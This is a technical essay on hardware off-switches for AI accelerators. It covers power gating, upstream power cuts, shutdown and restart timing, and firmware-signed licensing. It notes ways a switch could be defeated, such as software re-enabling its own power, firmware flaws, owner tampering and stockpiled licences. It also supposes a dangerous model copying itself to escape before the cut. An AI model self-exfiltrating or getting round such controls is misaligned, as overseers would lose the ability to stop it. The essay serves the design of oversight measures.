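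ReGate cut energy use by 15.5% on average, and by 8.5% to 32.8% depending on the workload, while slowing the chip by less than 0.5%. A more conventional version, which turned off whole components when they were idle, slowed some workloads by up to 4.6%. The savings depend on how well the open switches block leakage. Xue and Huang assumed that unpowered logic still leaks 3% of its usual amount and that sleeping memory leaks 25%. With the most pessimistic leakage they assumed, the savings fell to between 4.6% and 16.4%, which would still exceed a 2% loss in the switches.

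ReGate's switches sit in series with the arithmetic units, so they have to carry the units' full working current. Xue and Huang chose the number of switches so that a running chip loses no performance. This is decent evidence that on-die gates can carry the current of an accelerator's arithmetic units, although it comes from a layout and a power model.

An off-switch could also take less chip area than ReGate and be simpler to control. Three-quarters of the area ReGate adds is for the on-chip memory, which an off-switch can leave ungated, and the gates for both kinds of arithmetic unit take only 0.81%. The off-switch doesn't need to control thousands of units separately from one cycle to the next.

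ReGate leaves on the control logic, host connection and other peripherals, which account for 39.1–45.8% of static energy. If these also needed switches, in the same proportion as the multiply-and-add units, a fully gated chip would be about 6% larger. This is a rough extrapolation, since peripheral circuits draw less current for their size and could use smaller switches.

### Which blocks an off-switch has to cut

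Cutting power only to the matrix hardware, the obvious target, would leave a surprisingly capable chip. Xue and Huang's model of a TPUv5p has eight systolic arrays with 16,384 units each (131,072 in all) and six vector units with 1,024 lanes each (6,144 in all). If a lane does as much per cycle as one array unit, the vector units alone could sustain nearly 5% of the chip's normal rate. That is almost five times the 1% limit that some licensing proposals would put on an unlicensed chip.

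GPUs have a similar gap. AMD rates the MI455X at 5.03 quadrillion matrix operations a second for 16-bit numbers and 315 trillion vector operations, one-sixteenth as many. Models that use 4-bit numbers would lose more speed, because the matrix hardware handles them eight times as fast as 16-bit numbers.

Losing the matrix hardware would also slow a model less than the lost arithmetic capacity suggests. When a language model generates text one word at a time, memory usually limits its speed. Xue and Huang note that the multiplications are often too small to justify using a systolic array, so the compiler may assign them to the vector units. A model serving a few users might therefore run almost as fast without the matrix hardware, so an off-switch has to cut power to the vector units as well.

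On the MI455X, cutting power to the eight compute dies would stop the arithmetic and leave the rest of the package running. Those dies hold the 256 processors that do both kinds of arithmetic, while the large shared cache and most of the connections to the outside are on other dies in the same package. If the compute dies have their own supply line, the voltage regulator could cut their power without any switches on the silicon.

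A small switch could cut power to only the unit that fetches instructions in each processor core, but this seems better as a second barrier than as the only one. Without the fetch unit, the arithmetic units have no instructions to execute. In the older NVIDIA design that Zamani and colleagues analysed, the fetch unit accounts for 5% of a core's static power, compared with 17% for the floating-point units and 32% for the registers. However, the arithmetic units would stay powered, and one fault in the switch or one successful attack on it would restore the whole core.

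Cutting power to the memory interface would also stop the chip from running a large model, because the chip couldn't reach the memory stacks that hold the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 70 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, and the modeled TPUv5p has 128 megabytes of memory on the chip. The stacks could keep their contents in the self-refreshing mode that ReGate already uses, but the interface would have to stay on until the operator had copied out any evidence.

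The control logic and the host connection should probably stay on, because the chip needs a live circuit to receive permission to restart, and investigators may want its records. These circuits would still use some power, but that matters little if the aim is to stop the chip from running a model.

### Breaking a current that is still flowing

ReGate turns off units that have no work, so its results offer no evidence about cutting them off in the middle of a calculation. The difficulty there is inductance. All wiring resists changes in the current through it, and produces a voltage in proportion to how fast the current changes:

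V = L · di/dt

Suppose the power switches stop 1,250 amperes in 10 nanoseconds, through wiring with an inductance of only 1 picohenry. The voltage is

V = 10⁻¹² × 1,250 / 10⁻⁸ = 0.125 volts

which is 16% of the supply. For a Rubin GPU at 2,875 amperes it would be 0.29 volts, more than a third. The spike appears on the live side of the switch and adds to the supply voltage there. Any circuits that share that supply and are supposed to keep working, such as the control logic or the memory interface, would be exposed to it.

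On a real chip, capacitors on and near the die absorb part of the spike, while the package and board add inductance further out. The voltage regulator makes the problem worse because its coils keep delivering current briefly after the chip stops drawing it, so its output voltage rises until the control circuit responds.

Opening the switches more slowly removes much of this problem. Interrupting the same current through the same wiring over one microsecond instead of 10 nanoseconds produces 1.25 millivolts. An MI455X can do about 5 billion 16-bit matrix operations in that microsecond, a negligible amount of work for a large model.

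If the gate opens slowly under load, the voltage on the virtual rail falls gradually, and the logic becomes too slow for its clock and starts to produce wrong results. If the clock keeps running, the block may write those results to memory or send them to other chips before it stops working. A safe sequence therefore stops the clocks before opening the gate.

Halting the clocks also leaves much less current to interrupt. If leakage makes up 30% of the power in the illustrative chip, the current falls from 1,250 to 375 amperes, and even cutting it off in 10 nanoseconds would produce a voltage spike of less than 0.04 volts. But stopping every clock in the same cycle would cause another spike, because the other 875 amperes would stop at once. The clocks should therefore stop one region at a time, or slow down before they stop.

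Engineers have plenty of experience with such changes, because a chip's current also swings when its work starts or pauses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, during which synchronised changes in the GPUs' activity made the data centre's total power use fluctuate by tens of megawatts. The supply system therefore already has to tolerate large swings, but a power gate doesn't normally open during one.

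A forced shutdown would begin by stopping new instructions. In ReGate, the chip marks an unpowered unit as not ready, and any instruction that needs the unit has to wait. An off-switch could use the same marker, so the rest of the chip stalls instead of acting on bad data. The controller would then halt the clocks region by region, clamp the block's outputs and open the power switches in groups.

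The last group of switches to open carries more current than it normally does. With 0.8 volts across it, a switch of 0.128 ohms would pass about 6 amperes, fifty times its normal load, though a real transistor would limit the current before it reached that level. The first group to close when a discharged block powers up carries a similar overload, so designers already have to build switches that can withstand it briefly.

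If the power switches in the careful sequence wait for confirmation that the clocks have stopped, a fault or an attacker could keep the chip running by blocking that confirmation. A hardware timer could solve this by opening the switches after a fixed delay, even if the clocks were still running. The designers would then have to accept corrupted data and a larger voltage spike. They would also have to make sure that the switches and nearby circuits survive the spike, a requirement that energy-saving gates don't have to meet.

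### Cutting the power further upstream

Most of these electrical problems disappear a few centimetres away, on the input side of the voltage regulator. The supply there is at 48 volts, so the illustrative chip draws 21 amperes and a Rubin GPU draws about 48 amperes. The comparison below uses the Rubin figure for a single chip and AMD's Helios rack for the larger units.

| Where to cut | Voltage and current there | What stops | Main drawback |
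|---|---|---|---|
| Power switches on the die | 0.8 V, up to 2,875 A | Chosen blocks of one chip | Added area, a constant loss of power and a difficult interruption |
| Voltage regulator | 48 A at its 48 V input | One chip, or one of its supply lines | The owner can reach it |
| Server tray | 50 V, at least 160 A for the GPUs | Four GPUs and their host processor | The owner can reach it |
| Rack | 4,900 A at 50 V, or 306 A at 800 V | 72 GPUs and the switches that connect them | Stored energy may keep the chips running for a time |
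| Facility of 100 MW | About 1,650 A in each phase at 35,000 V | Nearly 30,000 GPUs, at most | Everything else in the building stops too |

The voltage regulator is the easiest of these to use as an off-switch for a single chip. It converts the voltage by switching current on and off, so turning it off only requires stopping that switching. Using it this way adds no resistance to the current path while the chip runs. However, the regulator is on the board, where someone with a soldering iron and a suitable power supply might bypass it. A switch on the die is much harder to reach, but it would require the area and the 2%.

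A tray or a rack is a natural unit for an operator to switch off. In AMD's Helios racks, management software already controls power events, and each tray draws its power from a 50-volt bar at the back. High current alone doesn't make power difficult to cut. A whole rack at 50 volts draws more current than any single chip's die, but it has room for large contacts and thick copper.

At 800 volts the current is smaller, but direct current at that voltage is difficult to interrupt. When a mechanical switch opens, the current can continue through the air as an arc. The arc is harder to put out than with alternating current, which falls to zero many times a second. According to Wccftech, 800-volt systems include solid-state relays and hot-swap components for safety. Such equipment could serve as an off-switch for a rack. It won't be everywhere soon, because NVIDIA's 800-volt power rack is only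 an option for Vera Rubin customers, according to TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (2026).

Stored energy makes it harder to stop chips by cutting power upstream. Backup batteries keep chips running when the supply fails, including when a government orders it cut, so a switch upstream of the batteries has to turn them off as well. Lee (2026), in *Nvidia Vera Rubin drives 800VDC, lifts BBU demand*, expects data centres to install more and better battery backup modules as they adopt the new power systems. NVIDIA's racks also smooth out changes in their power use, which lowered peak power by 13% in language-model training, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

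Scher and Thiergart take this into account in their two options for an "emergency chip shutdown". They were looking for ways rival states could prove to each other that their chips are idle. The first option is to unplug a whole data centre from both its primary and its backup supply. Outsiders could check this without entering the building, by measuring its power draw, knowing what generators are on the site, or perhaps using thermal imaging. Unplugging the data centre also stops any other computers in the building, so Scher and Thiergart advise against housing important ones with AI chips.

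The second option is to unplug particular chips or servers and leave the rest of the data centre running. Inspectors or cameras would have to confirm that the right machines are off. If the AI chips use noticeably more power or cooling than everything else, measurements from outside might be enough. Scher and Thiergart also suggest taking the chips out of their racks and stacking them on a table. This method needs no electronics, and it works because the chips can't run without special power, cooling and network equipment.

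A server's power connection is easy to reach, so an owner can easily restart unplugged chips, but an inspector can also easily see that they are off. This is clearest when the chips have been removed and stacked on a table. A chip whose arithmetic units have lost power looks much like an idle one, even on a power meter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require countries to power off AI hardware whenever inspectors can't be sure what it is doing, and to let them verify continually that it stays off. An unplugged server is better than a power gate for that kind of verification.

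Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also favour cutting power at the facility as the last resort. Four of the eight proposals for international agreements they compare include some kind of kill switch. They argue that if every chip is in a monitored building, a complete shutdown remains reliable even when the finer controls are in doubt, because the operator can cut power to all the chips from a single point. They considered only technical feasibility, not the legal and commercial objections, which would be considerable for a building with 30,000 working accelerators.

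Their argument also depends on knowing where the chips are, because a breaker is useless if nobody knows which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has located facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A power gate stays with the chip even at a hidden site, but it will open there only if an order reaches it or if it opens by itself when permission runs out.

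## How quickly the supply can be cut and restored

An accelerator's circuits can lose power in well under a millisecond once a valid order reaches it. Most of the delay in a shutdown comes earlier, while people or software detect a problem and decide what to do. The disruption comes mostly afterward, because the work on the chips has been lost.

### From the first sign of trouble to a dead circuit

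| Step | Plausible time | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Seconds to months | Whether anything visibly goes wrong |
| Decision | Almost none for an automatic rule, hours or days for officials | Who has to agree |
| Delivery of the command | About a second within one cluster | Network and software |
| Authentication | Typically milliseconds | The chip's security controller |
| Clock stop | Nanoseconds to about a microsecond | Whether the clocks stop region by region |
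| Switch opening | Nanoseconds to about a microsecond | Size of the block and the current in it |
| Rail discharge | Nanoseconds to tens of microseconds | Stored charge and leakage |

Hardware faults show how fast detection can be when the signal is clear. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a training system that Meta tested on about 98,000 GPUs. The system waits 60 seconds before it treats a silent GPU as failed, because one training step takes about 20 seconds. A separate diagnostic tool gathers data every 5 to 20 seconds and analyses it in less than 5 seconds. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Detecting a misbehaving model could take far longer because, unlike a broken GPU, it may not hold up the job.

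A human decision is slow too. The consultations that the AI Kill Switch Act requires before an emergency order would probably take hours. An expiring licence avoids this delay because somebody made the decision in advance.

Meta's system also gives an idea of how long an order to stop might take to reach the GPUs. It divides them into replicas, groups that each train a full copy of the model on part of the data, and the replicas must regularly agree on which of them are healthy. At the scale of 100,000 GPUs, an early version of this exchange took 9 seconds, and the engineers reduced it to 700 milliseconds. An order to stop is a simpler message, so delivering it in a second seems realistic within one cluster.

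The three electrical steps should take less than 100 microseconds in total. If officials need an hour to decide, the steps add only about one part in 36 million to the total time. Even if the chip kept calculating at full speed during those steps, an AMD MI455X would perform only about 500 billion 16-bit matrix operations. A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly 140 billion operations for each word it generates, so it would produce three or four more words. Designers therefore have little reason to use chip area for a faster off-switch.

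### Why some power switches take nanoseconds and others milliseconds

Xue and Huang give switching delays in clock cycles. The table converts them at 1.75 gigahertz, the clock speed of their model of a TPUv5p, so one cycle lasts 0.57 nanoseconds.

| Part | Time to turn on or off | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| One multiply-and-add unit | 1 cycle (0.6 ns) | 47 cycles (27 ns) |
| Whole systolic array | 10 cycles (6 ns) | 469 cycles (268 ns) |
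| Vector unit | 2 cycles (1 ns) | 32 cycles (18 ns) |
| Controller for high-bandwidth memory | 60 cycles (34 ns) | 412 cycles (235 ns) |
| Controller for links between chips | 60 cycles (34 ns) | 459 cycles (262 ns) |
| 4 KB of on-chip memory, sleeping with its data | 4 cycles (2 ns) | 41 cycles (23 ns) |
| 4 KB of on-chip memory, fully off | 10 cycles (6 ns) | 82 cycles (47 ns) |

Greaves describes turning on a region of a chip gradually, over tens of milliseconds, so that the surge doesn't put noise on supply lines shared with neighbouring regions. That is more than a million times as long as ReGate takes to turn on an array.

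Most of the gap comes from how much charge the switch has to supply. The average in-rush current is

I = C · V / t

where C is the capacitance of the block, V the voltage and t the time taken to charge it. Suppose a whole compute die has a capacitance of 10 microfarads. Charging it to 0.8 volts in 6 nanoseconds would take about 1,300 amperes, slightly more than the illustrative 1,000-watt chip draws at full load. Over a microsecond it would take only 8 amperes, plus whatever the waking block leaks. A single array has a small part of the die's capacitance, so it can wake in 10 cycles with a much smaller surge.

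The die itself would need far less than tens of milliseconds to power up safely. Such a slow start makes more sense for a subsystem with large capacitors of its own, since charging 10 millifarads over 10 milliseconds draws only 0.8 amperes. Greaves's examples are Bluetooth transceivers and audio inputs, which may stay off for a long time, so a slow start does little harm.

*AgileWatts* (Haj Yahya, Volos and colleagues, 2022) proposes putting most of a server processor core behind power switches like those Intel's Skylake uses for its wide vector units. Skylake wakes those units over about 15 nanoseconds, closing the switch cells one after another to limit the surge of current. The AgileWatts switches would control about 4.5 times the area and capacitance. To keep the surge within the same limit, the design wakes the core in five zones, one at a time, which takes 4.5 × 15 = 67.5 nanoseconds.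 If wake time keeps growing in proportion to capacitance, a block with a thousand times the capacitance of the vector units would need 15 microseconds. An accelerator could take less time, because its supply can deliver much more current than one processor core's.

The resistance of the switch also affects how quickly power can be cut and restored. In circuit simulations of an older GPU, Zamani and colleagues found that a floating-point unit took 457 nanoseconds to power down and up again through a narrow switch, and 18 nanoseconds when several transistors replaced it.

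All these delays are for idle blocks. A switch that opens under load has to limit how fast the current falls, but the supply already handles fast increases. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) reports that a GPU's current can rise by 2,000 amperes per microsecond or more when it goes from idle to full load. Designers usually allow the voltage to stray 5–10% from its target during such a change. If the current fell at the same rate, the switches could turn off 1,250 amperes in about 0.6 microseconds.

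### How long the remaining charge lasts

After the switch opens, the block runs on the charge left in its capacitance. If it keeps drawing a constant current, the charge lasts for

t = C · V / I

At 0.8 volts and 1,250 amperes, 10 microfarads of capacitance on the die drains in 6.4 nanoseconds, and 10 millifarads on the board drains in 6.4 microseconds. The board figure applies when the voltage regulator shuts down, because everything between the regulator and the transistors then has to drain. A switch on the die leaves the board's capacitors on the live side, so they don't delay the cutoff.

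Both capacitances are assumptions, but the component values that Zahner and colleagues list make them plausible. Capacitors built like ordinary transistors provide 1 to 3 nanofarads per square millimetre, and capacitors etched into deep trenches provide 300 to 1,500. A die of 800 square millimetres could therefore have anything from about 1 microfarad to more than 1,000. At the top of that range, the charge would last nearly a microsecond. On the board, 7 to 18 of the larger electrolytic capacitors provide 10 millifarads.

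If the clocks have already stopped, only leakage drains the rail. With leakage at 30% of full power, the current starts at 375 amperes, so the same sums give 21 nanoseconds for the die and 21 microseconds for the board. In fact it takes longer, because leakage falls along with the voltage. Zamani and colleagues model the unpowered block as a resistor R that discharges the capacitance C, which gives

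V(t) = V₀ · e^(−t/RC)

Here V₀ is the starting voltage and RC is the 21 nanoseconds or 21 microseconds just calculated. After one RC period, 37% of the voltage is left, and after three, 5%. Real transistors leak disproportionately little at low voltages, so the final part of the decay takes even longer. The rail never reaches zero because the open switch still lets a little current in.

The chip stops calculating long before the tail ends, but its memory can keep data for longer. Zamani and colleagues take 0.3 volts as a conservative minimum at which a GPU's registers still hold their data, and in the resistor model the rail takes about one period to fall that far. A shorter interruption could leave the old data in place, so an off-switch that has to erase the chip's working data should stay open much longer than one that only has to stop the calculation.

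Cutting the power further upstream takes longer because the equipment there stores more energy. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, the power supplies in these racks hold 65 joules per GPU in capacitors. A 1,000-watt chip would use that much in 65 milliseconds, though some of the energy is probably unusable because the voltage falls as the capacitors empty. Cutting the supply to the rack is thus thousands of times slower than shutting off the regulator, but the delay is still negligible compared with the time officials would take to decide.

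Someone watching a power meter may not be able to tell promptly that an AI workload has stopped. *AI Load Dynamics* (Li and Li, 2025) reports a laboratory test in which a small language model was trained on an RTX 4090 graphics card. When training paused, the current fell from near its peak to near idle within milliseconds. NVIDIA's newer racks smooth out such drops to spare the electricity grid a sudden change. If a workload ends abruptly, a "burner" in the GPU keeps using power without doing useful work, then tapers off.

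### Why waking up matters more than breaking even

Break-even time hardly matters for a switch that may open only a few times in a chip's life. Recharging 10 millifarads to 0.8 volts draws 6.4 millijoules from the supply, as much energy as the illustrative chip uses in 6.4 microseconds of normal work.

Wake-up latency matters more than shut-off latency because operators will want to test the switch, and because it will sometimes trip by mistake. Testing a single idle array takes nanoseconds, and a chip that used the same gates to save energy would in effect test them constantly. But these tests only show that the switches can open on an idle block. Testing whether they can interrupt a chip at full load requires stopping real work, which then takes minutes or hours to resume.

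Even so, a full test need not waste much computing time if operators run it right after saving their work. A monthly test followed by half an hour of reloading would take up less than 0.1% of a cluster's time. Operators could also run tests during interruptions that would have happened anyway. Salpekar and colleagues expect a hardware or software failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Each failure takes thousands of GPUs out of service, and operators could test the switches on those GPUs before the restart.

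### What a restart has to rebuild

How long an accelerator takes to recover from a power cut depends heavily on which memories lose their contents. The TPUv5p in Xue and Huang's study could refill its 128 megabytes of on-chip memory from the high-bandwidth memory beside it in about 46 microseconds. Refilling the high-bandwidth memory itself is much slower. Salpekar and colleagues measured about 60 milliseconds for a GPU to fetch one gigabyte from its host processor's memory. At that rate, refilling the 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory beside an NVIDIA B200 would take about 12 seconds, if the host still had the data.

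If the host has lost the data too, the cluster has to read it from shared storage. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on 480 B200s. Loading the model and the training data at the start of a session took 33 minutes on average.

The accelerators' connections also have to be restored. *Saving Idle Power and Engineering Hours by Powering Off/On Idle AI Accelerators* (2025), a technical disclosure, proposes turning whole accelerators off when idle and quickly re-establishing their links to the host, but it gives no timings. Linking the accelerators to one another takes longer as their number grows. In Meta's tests, it took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, using software that Meta had modified to start faster. *FFTrainer* (2025), a system for faster recovery, cites a slower case in which linking 2,048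 GPUs took 1,000 seconds. It adds that each process can load its part of the model only after the network is back, so the loading time comes on top of the time spent reconnecting.

Meta's restarts had two further delays. Getting a new set of GPUs from the company's own cloud could take up to five minutes, although keeping a few spares ready removed most of that. The first training step then took several minutes instead of 20 seconds, because the software had to compile code and set up its data supply. Servers that have lost power must also boot, which probably adds some minutes to all these figures.

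After a power cut, a training run resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the optimizer's state (the running averages that guide weight updates). The chips have to repeat any work done since that checkpoint. The table compares cutting power immediately with waiting for a new checkpoint first.

| | Lablup: 480 B200s | Salpekar and colleagues: 98,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Time between checkpoints | 1.4 to 3.3 hours | About 33 minutes |
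| Training lost in an unplanned stop | 59 minutes on average | About 17 minutes, if the stop comes at a random time |
| Reloading or restarting | 33 minutes | Up to 10 minutes |
| Total after an immediate cut | About 1.5 hours | Up to 27 minutes |
| Total if the cluster saves its state first | About 34 minutes | Up to 10 minutes, plus the time to save |

Recovery time depends heavily on luck, because a run must repeat the work done since its last checkpoint. *PHOENIX* (2026), which describes another recovery system, modelled a run on 64 servers in which one failure came 18 steps after a checkpoint and another came 2,366 steps after. At about two seconds a step, repeating the lost work takes 37 seconds after the first failure and 82 minutes after the second. A conventional restart added 150 seconds each time.

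Restarts can also fail. Lablup recorded 12 series of automatic attempts to restart a session, and only a third of them succeeded. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours when people handled the recovery. An authority that cuts power to a cluster for ten minutes should expect its owner to lose hours of computing time.

When a cluster that only runs a model to answer users loses power, it has no training to repeat, but it still has to reload the weights, and the users lose any answers in progress.

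If a switch trips by mistake on one chip, the damage can be smaller. Meta's new system takes only the affected replica offline, and the other eleven keep running. When the replica is ready to return, it copies the current state of the model from a healthy one. In the test, losing and restoring one replica stalled the whole cluster for about three minutes instead of ten. A single faulty switch would still lose about 4,900 GPU-hours, though the engineers found fixable causes for half of the delay before the replica returned. This recovery method doesn't work after the whole cluster shuts down, because no healthy replica remains to copy from.

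### Cutting at once or saving first

When a Skylake processor core enters its C6 sleep state, almost all the delay comes from saving data rather than switching off the power. The core first copies its cached data and internal state to memory that stays on. Haj Yahya and colleagues estimate that going to sleep takes about 87 microseconds, including 75 to empty the caches and 9 to save the state. Waking takes about 30 microseconds. Their proposed design, AgileWatts, would leave the caches powered and keep the state in place, so the core could go to sleep in under 20 nanoseconds and wake in under 80.

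The same is true of a cluster, but in seconds rather than microseconds. Saving a checkpoint took 18 to 32 seconds in Lablup's cluster. *TierCheck* (2026), which proposes a faster method, measured 11.5 to 20 seconds for three existing systems with a 40-billion-parameter model. Lablup's saves could probably be faster, because write requests spent 93% of their time waiting in a queue. Writing the whole 1,295-gigabyte checkpoint at the storage system's maximum speed would take about 5 seconds.

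Thirty seconds is a long time to leave a dangerous system running. In that time, a model that writes 50 words a second could write 1,500 more, and it might also copy itself. At two bytes per parameter, Lablup's model is 204 gigabytes. One server could send that over its 200-gigabit-per-second storage link in about eight seconds, although the connection to the outside world may be slower.

But the chip can save its state after it stops calculating if the off-switch cuts the arithmetic units first and leaves the memory on. In Xue and Huang's chip, a separate engine moves data between memories without using the arithmetic units. Nobody appears to have built such a sequence as an off-switch, so what follows is inference from how the training systems work.

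The accelerators might need to stay on for less than a second to save a checkpoint. In Lablup's cluster, a checkpoint goes from the GPUs to a buffer in the host's memory before it goes to storage. Each GPU's share is about 2.7 gigabytes, which would take roughly 0.2 seconds to copy at the rate Meta measured for copying in the other direction, from host memory to GPU. The accelerators could then lose all power while the hosts finished writing to storage. In Meta's system, the replicas hold identical copies of the model and only one of them has to save it, so an off-switch could cut power to about 90,000 of the 98,000 GPUs immediately.

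The effect of a cut also depends on when in a training step it happens. The GPUs spend most of the step calculating how the weights should change and exchanging the results, and they update the weights only at the end. If the arithmetic stops before the update, the memory still holds a complete model and the cluster loses at most one step of about 20 seconds. If it stops during the update, some weights will be new and others old, and the copy may be useless for resuming training. The switch could wait for the end of the step, but then the software under suspicion would control when the cut could happen.

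Whoever controls the host can delay any staged cut indefinitely, because the host's software has to do the copying. A fixed deadline in hardware would limit the delay. The arithmetic units would stop immediately, the external connections would close, and the rest of the chip would lose power after, for example, 60 seconds, whether or not the copy was complete. The deadline could be longer for a test, a suspected false alarm or an orderly legal shutdown. If the system may be trying to escape, cutting everything at once is worth losing an hour and a half of training.

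## Who can command the switch: firmware, keys and authority

A chip that can shut down in microseconds is no safer if its owner can cancel the order. The central objection to power gating as an off-switch is about control, and it is a short argument:

1. A power switch opens and closes on its controller's signal.
2. The controller runs firmware or takes commands from software.
3. The switch is therefore only as trustworthy as that code and whoever signs it, meaning whoever certifies cryptographically that it is genuine.

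The argument fits the power gates in existing chips well, but the designers of an off-switch could change how many controllers it has and what those controllers run.

### Two signals for one switch

A transistor conducts or blocks according to the voltage on its control electrode, and it can't check who put the voltage there. So a power switch does follow its controller, unless someone tampers with the silicon. But it can have more than one controller. Designers could make it close only when two separate circuits agree:

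closed = request AND permit

The ordinary power controller would send the request, and would still turn idle blocks off and busy ones on. A circuit that the owner's software can't reach would issue the permit. Software could still open the switch to save energy, but it couldn't close it without a permit. This would require roughly one extra logic gate for each group of switches. A second set of power switches in series would have the same effect, but it would double the voltage loss.

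Energy-saving designs need only the request, and ReGate shows how much authority that can give to software. Xue and Huang added an instruction called setpm ("set power mode") to the accelerator's instruction set, which puts a component in one of three modes. In "auto", the default, the hardware turns the component off when it is idle and on when work arrives. In "on" and "off", the program overrides the hardware. One instruction can address several units. The bits 1011, for example, select vector units 0, 1 and 3.

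The compiler writes these instructions into the AI program. When a gap between a vector unit's operations is longer than both the break-even time and twice the switching delay, the compiler puts an "off" at the start of the gap and an "on" at the end. This works well for saving energy, because the compiler knows the schedule in advance, while the hardware loses a few cycles detecting that a unit is idle. The same arrangement would be a serious flaw in an off-switch, because the program that someone wanted to stop could contain the instruction that restores its own power.

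Removing the setpm instruction wouldn't be enough to keep a unit off, because in "auto" mode any new operation wakes it. The permit has to override both the program and the automatic waking.

Power gating can also leak information through timing. *GATEBLEED*, by Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues, measured how long a power-gated matrix unit in Intel processors took to wake and used the delays to infer whether particular records had been in a model's training data.

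### How a chip decides which firmware is genuine

If firmware controls the permit, the chip must reject firmware that the owner has altered. It does this with digital signatures, which use a pair of keys. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for each firmware file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. Changing even one bit of the file makes the check fail.

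Chips apply this check at startup, in a procedure called secure boot:

1. When power arrives, the chip runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the hardware.
2. That program reads the next piece of firmware and checks its signature against a public key that the owner can't change.
3. If the signature is valid, the chip runs the new piece, which checks the one after it in the same way. If not, the chip refuses to start.

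The fixed program and the key are the root of trust. Nothing earlier in the chain checks them, so a mistake in either undermines every later stage.

An old firmware file still has a valid signature, so an owner could reinstall it to remove a restriction that was added later. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up and that records the lowest firmware version the chip will accept. Manufacturers can build the counter from eFuses, tiny links on the chip that burn out permanently. The chip can also prove its state to outsiders through attestation, in which it signs a report about itself with its own private key. The manufacturer keeps a list of the matching public keys.

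Data-centre GPUs already have much of this firmware and key security. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes NVIDIA's product brief for a version of the H100. According to the brief, a security device authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU can boot. The brief also lists rollback protection and key revocation, which lets the maker cancel a compromised key.

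A valid signature shows where the code came from, but the code may still contain mistakes. If the manufacturer signs a release with a security flaw, chips can keep running that release until their ratchets move past it. An owner who wanted to use the flaw would decline the update. Secure boot checks code as it loads, so it may not catch an attacker who takes over running firmware.

These protections work best against an AI program on the chip. If the power controller is a separate processor with signed firmware, the program needs to find a flaw in the controller's code or get a malicious version signed. The owner has more options, including refusing updates and attacking the board with tools. The manufacturer hardly needs to attack anything, because the controller accepts any code signed with the manufacturer's key.

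### Licences in a firmware update

In January 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, and a separate group led by Aarne, proposed "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it has an up-to-date digital licence. Petrie then designed the simplest version that chip makers might add to existing accelerators with a firmware update. The purpose was to enforce US export controls and, in an emergency, to let regulators stop dangerous training runs by withholding new licences.

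Each licence is a small signed file containing the identity of one chip, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip handles it as follows:

1. After secure boot, the chip looks for an unused licence in its memory. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance makes sense, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
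2. If there is no such licence, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If there is one, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.75 gigahertz, the clock speed of Xue and Huang's TPUv5p model, that is 6.6 days of work.

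The scheme needs firmware verification, rollback protection, a unique identity for each chip, and some permanent memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie concluded from the product brief that the H100 probably had all of these, but couldn't tell how much of the secure memory was free. The free space might be only tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence burned one fuse and the chip had 100 to spare, each licence would have to cover about 18 days for the fuses to last a five-year chip life.

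Restarts make the shortage worse, because a chip that loses power also loses whatever was left on its meter. A chip that restarted once a week would use up 100 fuses in under two years. A power gate that cut only the arithmetic units would avoid this, since the meter would stay powered and keep its count. Petrie also offers a way to do without the fuses. At each startup, the chip would generate a request containing random data, and the regulator would sign that request. The owner couldn't reuse an old approval, because it wouldn't match the new random data. However, every restart would then depend on a reply from the regulator.

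Petrie acknowledged that the firmware version can't stop every attack. An owner might tamper with the wires that carry the meter's readings, find a way to use the chip that avoids the licence check, or disable whatever halts the chip. Comparing several meters would make tampering harder. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the counters in existing GPUs the weakest basis for metering against a determined adversary, because firmware can access them and their designers meant them for debugging. Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them, so Petrie proposes making them prove by attestation that they have used their existing licences before they get more.

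The design does not specify how the chip halts, and a power gate is an obvious option. When the meter reached zero, the firmware would withdraw the permit and the power switches would open. An attacker would then have to restore the voltage, not just skip a line of code. But if the firmware that reads the licence also controls the switch, a single flaw in it could defeat both the licence check and the switch.

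RAND's variant would drop an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance instead of halting it, which is gentler on an owner whose licence is late. A power gate could crudely imitate this by keeping the arithmetic units on for 10 milliseconds in every second, but each cycle would wipe their registers and cause another in-rush current, so slowing the clock seems better.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a robust version six. The work would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because a licence check doesn't have to recognise what kind of work the chip is doing. Deployment could follow within a year. In December 2025 NVIDIA instead launched software that tracks the location of its data-centre GPUs, and again denied that the GPUs had a kill switch, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service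 Tracks GPU Location* (2025).

### A control path with no software in it

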